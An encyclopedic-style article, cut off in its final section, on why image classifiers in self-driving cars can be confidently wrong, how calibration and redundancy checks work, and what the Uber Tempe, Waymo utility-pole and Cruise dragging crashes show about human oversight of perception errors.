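# Human oversight of confident image-classifier errors in safety-critical perception

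## How an image classifier can be wrong and confident

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives it one label from a fixed list, such as "vehicle", "pedestrian" or "cyclist". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers (the weights) that engineers tune on large collections of labelled pictures. Self-driving cars use classifiers to identify what is on the road, and hospitals use them to help read scans. A classifier sometimes gives a wrong label, and it can assign that label a probability close to 100%. Two classifiers can also give different labels to the same object. In a car, either failure can lead to a crash, so companies rely partly on people to catch such errors: a driver who watches the road, staff who advise the car from a distance, or reviewers who go through recordings before and after driving.

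How much a person can do depends on the car. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Arguments about oversight mostly concern two of these levels:

- Level 2: the car steers and controls its speed, and a person in the driver's seat must watch the road and take over at any moment.
- Level 4: the car does all the driving within set limits, such as certain streets or weather, and brings itself to a safe stop if something fails, so nobody has to stand ready to take over.

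### From a picture to a probability

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple function to the results. The layers near the end produce a list of numbers called features, which summarise the picture. ViT-B/16, a widely used network, has 768 of them. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, which is that class's score. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write this last step as $z = W\phi(x) + b$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features for picture $x$, $W$ and $b$ are weights, and $z$ is the list of scores.

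Scores can be any size, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 100%:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier is given a picture of a person pushing a bicycle across the road. The right label is "pedestrian", since the person is walking, but the classifier's (invented) scores are 8 for "vehicle", 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "cyclist". $e^8$ is about 2,981, $e^2$ about 7.4 and $e^1$ about 2.7, which makes about 2,991 in total. "Vehicle" therefore gets a probability of 2,981 / 2,991, or 99.7%, while "pedestrian" gets 0.25% and "cyclist" 0.09%.

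Confidence means the highest of these probabilities, here 99.7%. Engineers also call it the maximum softmax probability. It depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to all three scores would change nothing. Each extra point of gap between two scores multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7, so a gap of six points makes "vehicle" 403 times as probable as "pedestrian". The probabilities must also add up to 100% over the list, so the classifier would split 100% between vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist even if the picture showed a cow.

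Reducing a picture to a single confidence score loses a good deal of information. Shin and Kim point out that, for any given picture, small changes to the features in ViT-B/16 affect the confidence along only one direction out of 768. Small changes along the other 767 barely change it, even if they make the picture look quite unlike the usual members of its class.

A confident error is a wrong label with confidence high enough for the system to act on it without further checks. If a car acts on any label above 90%, the bicycle example is a confident error. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, uses a much lower threshold and counts any wrong label with confidence above $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With three classes, that would include a wrong label at 34%. The higher threshold is more useful for studying oversight, because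 a rule that sends low-confidence pictures to a person could catch the error at 34% but would miss the bicycle error at 99.7%.

### Why training pushes confidence up

Engineers train most classifiers by minimising cross-entropy loss. For one picture the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In the bicycle example that is $-\ln(0.0025)$, or about 6, which is a large penalty. The training program adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the average loss over the training pictures.

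The loss goes on falling after the labels are already right. Take a training picture of a pedestrian that the network labels correctly, and multiply its scores by two and then by three:

| Scores (pedestrian, vehicle, cyclist) | Probability of "pedestrian" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 84.4% | 0.170 |
| 6, 2, 0 | 98.0% | 0.021 |
| 9, 3, 0 | 99.7% | 0.003 |

The label is the same in every row, so the network has become no more accurate, but the loss has dropped by a factor of more than 60. Because the loss never quite reaches zero, training always puts some upward pressure on the scores. The same weights also produce the scores for pictures that the network gets wrong, so those scores can grow too. If the scores for the bicycle picture had been a quarter of their size (2, 0.5 and 0.25), "vehicle" would have come out at 72%, low enough for many systems to treat as doubtful.

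Guo, Pleiss and colleagues gave this account of overconfidence, still the standard one, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the share of wrong labels on test pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss rose because the network's probabilities got worse. They also found a larger mismatch between confidence and accuracy in deeper and wider networks, though they said they could not claim causality.

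A later paper, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), shows which pictures are affected. Xie and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) for 200 passes through the data and found that its confidence matched its accuracy best at around pass 60. They then sorted the pictures by the network's confidence at that pass. With further training, its confidence stayed high on the pictures it was already sure of and rose steadily on the doubtful ones until it was nearly as high. By the end, this had mostly erased a distinction that would have been useful to a human reviewer. Xie and colleagues saw the same effect in a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, so the problem is not limited to 2017 designs. Their remedy adds a penalty when the final probabilities stray too far from the early ones.

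### Pictures unlike the training pictures

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. For a car, it might be snow, a foreign city, or a combination of familiar things that rarely occur together. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) also lists medical cases, such as a different scanner, mix of patients, or way of staining tissue.

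An image classifier can be confident even when a picture shows no recognisable object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated pictures that look like static or abstract patterns to people. Leading networks of the time labelled them as digits or everyday objects, in many cases with 99.99% confidence. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments on newer networks, including a vision transformer, and still got near-certain labels for meaningless pictures. People can also alter an image so that a classifier mislabels it with high confidence, and the same altered image often works on several models.

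Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem about why this can happen in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. ReLU is a function that many networks apply after each weighted sum. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

1. A ReLU network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Inside each region, every class score is a linear function of the input (plus a constant).
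2. Take any picture and multiply all its pixel values by a number $\alpha$ that keeps growing. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the input eventually enters one last region and never leaves it.
3. From then on each score changes along a straight line, and different classes have different slopes. If the vehicle score grows by 0.5 for each unit of $\alpha$ and the pedestrian score by 0.2, the gap between them is 3 at $\alpha = 10$ and 30 at $\alpha = 100$.
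4. Softmax turns a gap of 3 into about 95% (with only those two classes) and a gap of 30 into something that a computer prints as 100%.

The theorem covers almost every starting picture and requires only the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. Dividing all the scores by a constant afterwards doesn't help, because the gap between them still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older design, the radial basis function network, instead gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes once the input is far enough from the training data.

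Pixel values have a maximum, so a camera image can't be multiplied by 100, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Their measurements are therefore more relevant than the proof. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, and then gave it pictures that belonged to none of them. Its average confidence was 95% on ordinary test pictures, 80% on photographs of house numbers, 74% on classrooms and 83% on random noise. A sensible answer for a house number would be about 10% for each class. They also scaled up noise pictures until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then cut the pixel values back to the allowed range. The network was still more than 95% confident on nearly all of the resulting pictures.

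Hein and colleagues then retrained the network to give equal probabilities on noise. Average confidence fell to 10% on noise and 26% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, whose pictures have the same style as the training set but show other kinds of things, it stayed at 76%. The CIFAR-100 figure is the worrying one for road safety, because a picture of a person pushing a bicycle looks nothing like noise. It contains a person, wheels and a road, all of which appeared many times in training, and the error comes from how the network weighs them. The pressure of cross-entropy training probably explains such an error better than the theorem does.

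### What calibration promises

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct labels at that confidence. Guo and colleagues give the standard example: out of 100 labels with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the label it gives, $Y$ the correct label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. To measure how far a real classifier falls short, researchers sort its labels into bins by confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The average of those gaps, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its share of the $n$ labels, is the expected calibration error:

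$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured a calibration error of 4.9% for LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s, and 16.5% for their 110-layer network. They reduced the larger network's error to 1.3% with a simple method called temperature scaling, which divides every score by one number $T$ before softmax. Engineers choose $T$ using pictures kept out of training. Temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong label, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. With $T = 2$, the bicycle picture would still be labeled "vehicle", at 92.6% confidence instead of 99.7%.

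Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can be confident and wrong. Suppose a classifier with an expected calibration error of zero labels 10,000 objects, 9,000 of them with 99% confidence and 1,000 with 70%. It gets 90 wrong in the first group and 300 wrong in the second. If a person reviews every label below 90% confidence and makes no mistakes, they correct the 300 errors, but the other 90 remain.

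Those 90 errors need not be spread evenly. Calibration describes the whole group of labels at a given confidence, so the 99% would still be accurate if the 90 wrong labels were all on people pushing bicycles and the 8,910 correct ones were all on ordinary cars. The classifier would then be wrong about every person pushing a bicycle in the group.

*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applies temperature scaling to every classifier before searching for confident errors, so poor calibration cannot account for the errors it finds. Even a classifier with respectable accuracy for its design can make many errors. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a single small network on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy, and it still misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images.

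### What has changed in newer models

It is now too simple to say that modern networks are overconfident, though this was a fair summary in 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models and found that the newest, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older generation. Their calibration also worsened more slowly under distribution shift.

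*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested a still newer group of classifiers and found confidence that was too low rather than too high. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million web photographs in 1,000 classes, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 9.4% because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer was right less often (81.8%) but had a calibration error of 3.8%. So accuracy and calibration no longer improve together, as they did in the 2021 comparison. Confidence that is too low is safer than confidence that is too high, because it leads to extra checks.

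Hekler and colleagues also found that distribution shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every kind of network they tested, although newer networks had more room before they became overconfident. The newer networks lost their advantage on medical images. When the researchers retrained the networks on photographs of skin lesions and then degraded the images, calibration error rose with the error rate in both new and old designs. They suspect that the newer networks had coped well on ImageNet because they had already learned from a vast number of similar photographs.

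Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, several of them medical. They found that classifiers built on foundation models (large networks that have already learned from huge general collections of pictures) were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, with and without shift. This need not conflict with the results in *Beyond Overconfidence*, because none of the medical networks in that paper were trained from scratch. Both sets of results fit the idea that earlier learning helps calibration, and helps most when the new pictures resemble the old ones. If that is right, it should help least with rare road scenes.

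Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can also be overconfident. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that recent open models were overconfident on medical questions in every test, and that larger models were no better.

### When two models label the same picture

If one classifier's confidence can mislead, an obvious idea is to ask a second classifier. A conflict occurs when two models or sensors, or one system at two moments, give different labels for the same object. For the person with the bicycle, two models can produce four kinds of outcome:

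| Outcome | Model A | Model B | Result of comparing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | pedestrian | pedestrian | Agreement, and no error to find |
| One right | vehicle | pedestrian | Conflict, with no indication of which model is right |
| Both wrong, different labels | vehicle | cyclist | Conflict, and choosing either label would be a mistake |
| Both wrong, same label | vehicle | vehicle | Agreement, and the error goes through |

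A comparison misses only the last kind of error. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong label that passes every check in use. Which errors are silent therefore depends on the checks. In a car with one model, whose only check is a 90% confidence threshold, the error in the bicycle example is silent. If the car also has a second model that outputs "pedestrian", the two labels conflict, and the system or a person still has to resolve the conflict correctly.

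If two models each mislabeled 5% of pictures independently, both would be wrong on only 0.25%, sometimes with different labels. Real models often learn from similar pictures by similar methods, and their errors overlap more than they would by chance. In an extreme case, Nguyen and colleagues used one network to generate meaningless pictures and then gave them to a second network, sometimes one with a different design that had learned from the same data. Both networks labeled some of the pictures with at least 99.99% confidence, while other pictures fooled only the network they were made for.

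### Classifying, detecting and tracking

A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, so a car also needs a detector and a tracker. The detector finds the objects in a picture and draws a labelled box around each. The tracker links each object's boxes from one moment to the next, so that the car can treat them as a single object with a path and a speed.

Each step of detection adds its own errors. Valdenegro-Toro describes a detector that labelled plates of food as "person" with 77% and 81% confidence after he converted a colour photograph to greyscale, and he notes that false detections like these could make a car stop suddenly. A detector can also label a pedestrian correctly but place them on the sidewalk instead of the road. If it misses an object altogether, it produces no box, label or confidence score, so a rule that flags low confidence can't catch the error.

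When a car tracks an object over time, a single system's labels can conflict from one frame to the next. If the label for the person with the bicycle changes from "vehicle" to "cyclist" and back, the car may predict a different path each time. A steady wrong label is harder to catch, because twenty frames in a row of "vehicle" at 99.7% look like strong evidence, even though all twenty may come from the same mistake.

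## How a wrong label leads to a crash

A wrong label becomes dangerous when the rest of the driving software uses it to predict where an object will go, and the car then steers and brakes based on that prediction. The harm one mistake can do depends on how heavily each later step relies on the label, which varies between companies. The best-documented system is the one Uber was testing in Arizona in 2018, because a fatal crash led federal investigators to publish how it worked.

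### What each step takes from the label

Uber's test car carried a lidar unit (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), eight radars and a set of cameras. In the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describe what the software did with each object:

1. It detected the object, tracked it from moment to moment, and calculated its heading and speed.
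2. It combined data from the three kinds of sensor and labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.
3. It used the label to assign the object a goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of driving along that lane.
4. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) to predict several possible paths.
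5. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, it changed the car's speed or steering.

The label therefore had little to do with whether the car noticed something, and a great deal to do with what the car expected to happen next. Suppose an object two lanes to the left is moving towards the car's lane at walking pace, far from any crosswalk. Uber's software would have treated it differently under each label:

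| Label | Goal | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or bicycle | Follow the lane | Along its present lane, clear of the car |
| Other | None | Stays where it is, so no obstacle unless already in the car's path |
| Pedestrian | None | Can be across the road, based on observed movement, if the label stays the same |

Only the last row calls for early braking. The software also stopped using an object's tracking history for prediction whenever the object's label changed. A change from "vehicle" to "other" therefore discarded the evidence that the object was moving sideways.

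Time matters because a car needs distance to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, give a formula for a comfortable stop:

$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250f}$$

Here $d$ is the stopping distance in metres, $s$ the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction of the road. At 45 mph (72 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$), the car covers 20 metres before it starts to brake and another 28 while braking. The total of 48 metres is about 2.4 seconds of driving at that speed. On wet asphalt with $f = 0.25$, the total is 104 metres, or 5.2 seconds. If the classifier corrects its label only one second before impact, the car cannot stop in time on either surface.

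### The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Uber's car, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had working streetlights, but no crosswalk at that point. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

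The table below combines the software log and the analysis of the video of the operator from the NTSB's full investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | – | – | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection, about 350 feet (107 m) ahead |
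| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | Lidar treats her as a new object, with no history |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | History lost |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and left lane | History lost at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | History lost |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | |
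| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | History lost; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; one-second hold on braking begins |
| About 1 | – | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hold ends; alert sounds; car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |
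| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

The software never labelled the woman "pedestrian". From 5.2 seconds before impact, every label in the log came from lidar, and this one system's successive labels contradicted one another. Such rapid changes are a sign that something is wrong with the labelling, and they began early enough for the car to slow down. The software ignored this sign and planned around each label in turn. Each time the label changed, it lost the history that would have shown her walking steadily across the road. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every path it predicted for her stayed out of the car's lane.

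The NTSB traced the missing label to a design choice as well as to faulty recognition. Its investigators wrote that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Yet Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told the investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The timeline lists no confidence scores, so it doesn't show whether a confidence threshold would have flagged any of these labels for a check.

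The delay in braking then used up most of the remaining time. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation requiring deceleration greater than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real, or until the operator took over. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent, unnecessary braking. The operator got no warning when the delay began. If the car still could not avoid a collision within those braking limits after the second had passed, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

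Removing the hold alone would probably not have prevented the collision. At the permitted rate of change, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build from zero to full permitted force, and only 1.2 seconds remained. By the formula above, the car had to start reacting about 2.4 seconds before impact to stop comfortably, when the software classified her as a bicycle in the next lane. Harder braking 1.2 seconds before impact could still have reduced the impact speed and perhaps saved her life.

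### The operator and the missing safeguards

With emergency braking restricted in this way, Uber relied on the operator to handle the software's errors. She had placed her phone low in the centre console, and a television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction near the time of the crash.

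The operator could have seen the pedestrian. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards a colleague standing at the roadside in dark clothes with a bicycle, and spotted her from 637 feet away. The investigators found that people at the scene could see much further than the dashboard video suggests. In the video, the pedestrian appears only about two seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

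The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a failure to counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it moved to one. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

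The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This suggests that a much simpler system might have saved her without a person's help, although Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

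Uber changed the software before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now kept an object's history when the label changed, could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and no longer had the hold on braking. Uber simulated the crash with a newer version, which labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Because the new version contained many changes, the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of each one. Keeping the history might have been enough even with the wrong label, since an "other" object that moves steadily towards the car's lane is still a reason to slow down.

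### A pole with a low damage score

Driving software also makes judgements that work much like labels and can go wrong in the same way. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to a passenger in Phoenix pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. The Robot Report noted that the poles there stood level with the road instead of on a curb. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody.

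In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the company listed four conditions that together could produce such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
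- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo did not define the damage score. Presumably it estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that a car doesn't have to brake hard for a plastic bag. If so, the car could have correctly identified the pole and still hit it, because the planning software acted on the score.

The list also shows how the error could stay hidden. A car would pass every pole safely if it drove down the middle of the alley or pulled over where the map had a hard edge. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a commentary on the recall, makes much the same point about the pullover and asks how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles and corrected both the software and the map. The map correction helps on its own, because a hard edge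 keeps the car away from a pole regardless of the pole's score.

### A frontal strike treated as a side impact

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released an analysis of the causes by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

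The Cruise car correctly labelled the pedestrian as she crossed in front of it, and still did when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but its software checked only for collisions involving the Cruise car. After the Nissan hit her, the label became intermittent. According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the Cruise car lost track of her 2.0 seconds before hitting her and last labelled her correctly at 0.3 seconds. It began to brake at 0.25 seconds because it detected something in the space ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

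The more serious mistake followed when the software classed the collision as a side impact. Just before contact, the lidar sensors that the collision system depended on could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the car's record of her position was wrong, so the software placed her beside the car. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal collision with a person, but it responded to a side impact by pulling over to the edge of the road. It came to rest 1.78 seconds after contact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. It stopped for good only after the resistance of her body had made the wheels slip.

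Exponent ruled out the intermittent pedestrian label as a factor in the dragging. The collision system treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person, so a steady label would have led to the same response. The errors that mattered were the wrong position for the pedestrian and a mistake in the map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and could have stopped there, but because of the map error it kept looking for a place to pull over.

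Exponent and Koopman disagree more about how to judge the first collision than about its physics. Both accept that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane. Exponent stresses that a reasonable human driver would probably not have reacted in time. Koopman objects that the software in effect stopped accounting for a person it had just tracked being hit a few feet away, and that a computer that companies promote for its fast reactions should do better. About the car's second movement, they agree that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without looking.

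Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 vehicles. The company estimated that its collision software could cause a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

### From errors per object to errors per hour

Even a very rare fault can recur often in a large fleet. The number of dangerous errors per fleet-hour (one hour of driving by the whole fleet) is roughly

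$$D = M \times n \times e \times m \times h,$$

where $M$ is the number of miles the fleet drives in an hour, $n$ the number of objects a car meets per mile, $e$ the share of objects that get a wrong label, $m$ the share of wrong labels that pass every check, and $h$ the share of those silent errors that lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. Multiplying $e$ by $m$ gives the number of silent errors per object.

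Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so its fleet covers about 24,000 miles every hour. The other values in this estimate are invented for illustration. If each car meets 50 objects per mile, mislabels one in 10,000 and fails to catch one in 100 of those mistakes, then one object in a million produces a silent error. The fleet meets 1.2 million objects an hour, so it makes 1.2 silent errors an hour. If one silent error in 1,000 is dangerous, the fleet makes 0.0012 dangerous errors an hour, or one about every five weeks.

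| Change to the starting values | Dangerous errors per fleet-hour | One every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0012 | 5 weeks |
| The fleet drives twice as far | 0.0024 | 2.5 weeks |
| A further check catches 90% of the silent errors | 0.00012 | 50 weeks |
| A further check catches only 10%, because it tends to make the same mistakes | 0.00108 | 5.5 weeks |
| Existing checks miss half of wrong labels, not one in 100 | 0.06 | 17 hours |
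| One silent error in 100 is dangerous | 0.012 | 3.5 days |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the most important inputs are those that could plausibly be furthest from their assumed values. Mileage is easy to measure, and a company can count objects. The share of errors that pass the checks is much harder to know. It can range from tiny to nearly total, depending on whether the checks fail on the same objects as the classifier.

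The share of silent errors that are dangerous is also uncertain, and it depends on which objects are mislabelled. Mislabelling a parked van as a truck rarely matters. Suppose, however, that all the silent errors involved people walking bicycles across the road, and that one in 20 was dangerous. The overall rate would still be one silent error per million objects, but the fleet would make a dangerous error every 17 hours instead of every five weeks. A low overall error rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless it comes with separate rates for the road users most likely to get hurt.

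Cruise estimated that its fault, a misread collision rather than a wrong object label, would recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the fault would appear about once every 2.5 to 25 weeks in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

### How often driverless cars crash

These crashes are a small part of the record. Waymo's own comparison reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault. The reduction was 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians.

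Waymo counted its own crashes from federally required reports and calculated the human injury rate from police records in the same cities. It left out freeways, adjusted for the streets its cars use most, and raised the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That last adjustment is reasonable but rests on a national estimate. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would still be large, at about 74%.

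An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though the difference was smaller. They had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate than for human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover later years and a different kind of crash. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not apply to other places or other companies' cars.

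The crash record puts a rough limit on the invented numbers above. Waymo's rate works out to about 180 injury crashes from all causes over the 271 million miles. One dangerous error every 17 hours would have meant about 680 errors, which is hard to reconcile with the record unless most of them ended harmlessly. One every five weeks would have meant about 14. Even if all 14 had injured someone, they would account for about 8% of the injury crashes, and only an investigation of each crash could identify them.

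## Five views of how to catch confident errors

The estimate above depends heavily on the share of wrong labels that pass every check, which is hard to measure. Engineers, regulators and safety researchers disagree about how to reduce that share. Some would rely on the classifier's own uncertainty estimates, others on a second model, a second kind of sensor, or a person who can overrule the car. A fifth group thinks people are badly suited to supervising a fast machine, and would rather have them improve the data, test the software, investigate failures and decide when the cars should stop running. Few companies use only one kind of check, so much of the argument is about which one a car should depend on when the others fail.

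### Let the classifier report its doubt

In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues assume that perfect accuracy is unrealistic. They would rather have a classifier withhold a doubtful label than give its best guess, so that the rest of the system can detect the problem and handle it another way. In their example, when the classifier withholds the label for a road sign, the car can check GPS data or alert the driver to take control. Ideally the classifier would reject every wrong label and no right ones. They add that rejecting every label would prevent all errors but make the classifier useless.

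In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) propose a rule that uses the classifier's probabilities for every class instead of only the highest. The system compares these probabilities with their average for correct predictions of the same class, and sends the picture to a person if the two are too far apart. The rule adds little computation because the classifier already produces the probabilities, and it needs no second network or new sensor.

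A company can also choose how much work to give people by setting coverage, the share of images that a system handles without sending them to a person. The fleet in the estimate above met 1.2 million objects an hour. At 99% coverage, people would receive 12,000 objects an hour. If each took ten seconds to judge, the company would need about 33 reviewers at any moment. At 99.9% coverage, it would need three or four.

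Supporters of this view know that confidence can mislead. Khokhar and colleagues cite the theorem about ReLU networks and say that no existing method fully solves the problem. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a refinement in which the classifier proposes a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system acts on the label if there is only one, and a person picks if there are several. This gives the person a narrower question, but only when the classifier has some doubt. In the bicycle example, with "vehicle" at 99.7%, the set would probably contain only "vehicle", and nobody would see the picture.

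### Check one model with another

A second model can expose an error by assigning a different label, even when both models have high confidence. The "Arguing Machines" experiment applied this idea to driving, with a person settling the disagreements.

Safety engineers have long run several independently written versions of a program side by side, and Khokhar and colleagues apply the practice to classifiers. They assess a pair of models by disagreement, the share of images on which the two give different labels, and double fault, the share that both get wrong. A good pair has high disagreement and low double fault. Two models that always agree are no better than one, however accurate they are. Khokhar and colleagues also warn that adding a bad model can pull a group of models towards the wrong answer.

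The second model can do a different job from the first. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI system in the car that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that risk a collision. Another system, the Critic, looks for bad driving in recordings and simulations. Waymo writes that without the Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Waymo doesn't say whether the system that checks paths identifies objects itself. If it relies on the driving software's labels, a wrong label could lead it to approve an unsafe path.

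Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, checks camera detections with a second method that also uses cameras. Its software detects vehicles by their appearance in one camera and by triangulation between several. The two methods use different information, so a strange paint job that causes an error in the first might not affect the second, but both need the vehicle to be visible to the cameras.

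### Use sensors with different physics

Mobileye's main safety argument goes further by relying on two perception subsystems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each has to detect everything and build a complete model of the surroundings. According to Mobileye, the chance of missing a critical object is then the chance that the cameras miss it multiplied by the chance that radar and lidar miss it.

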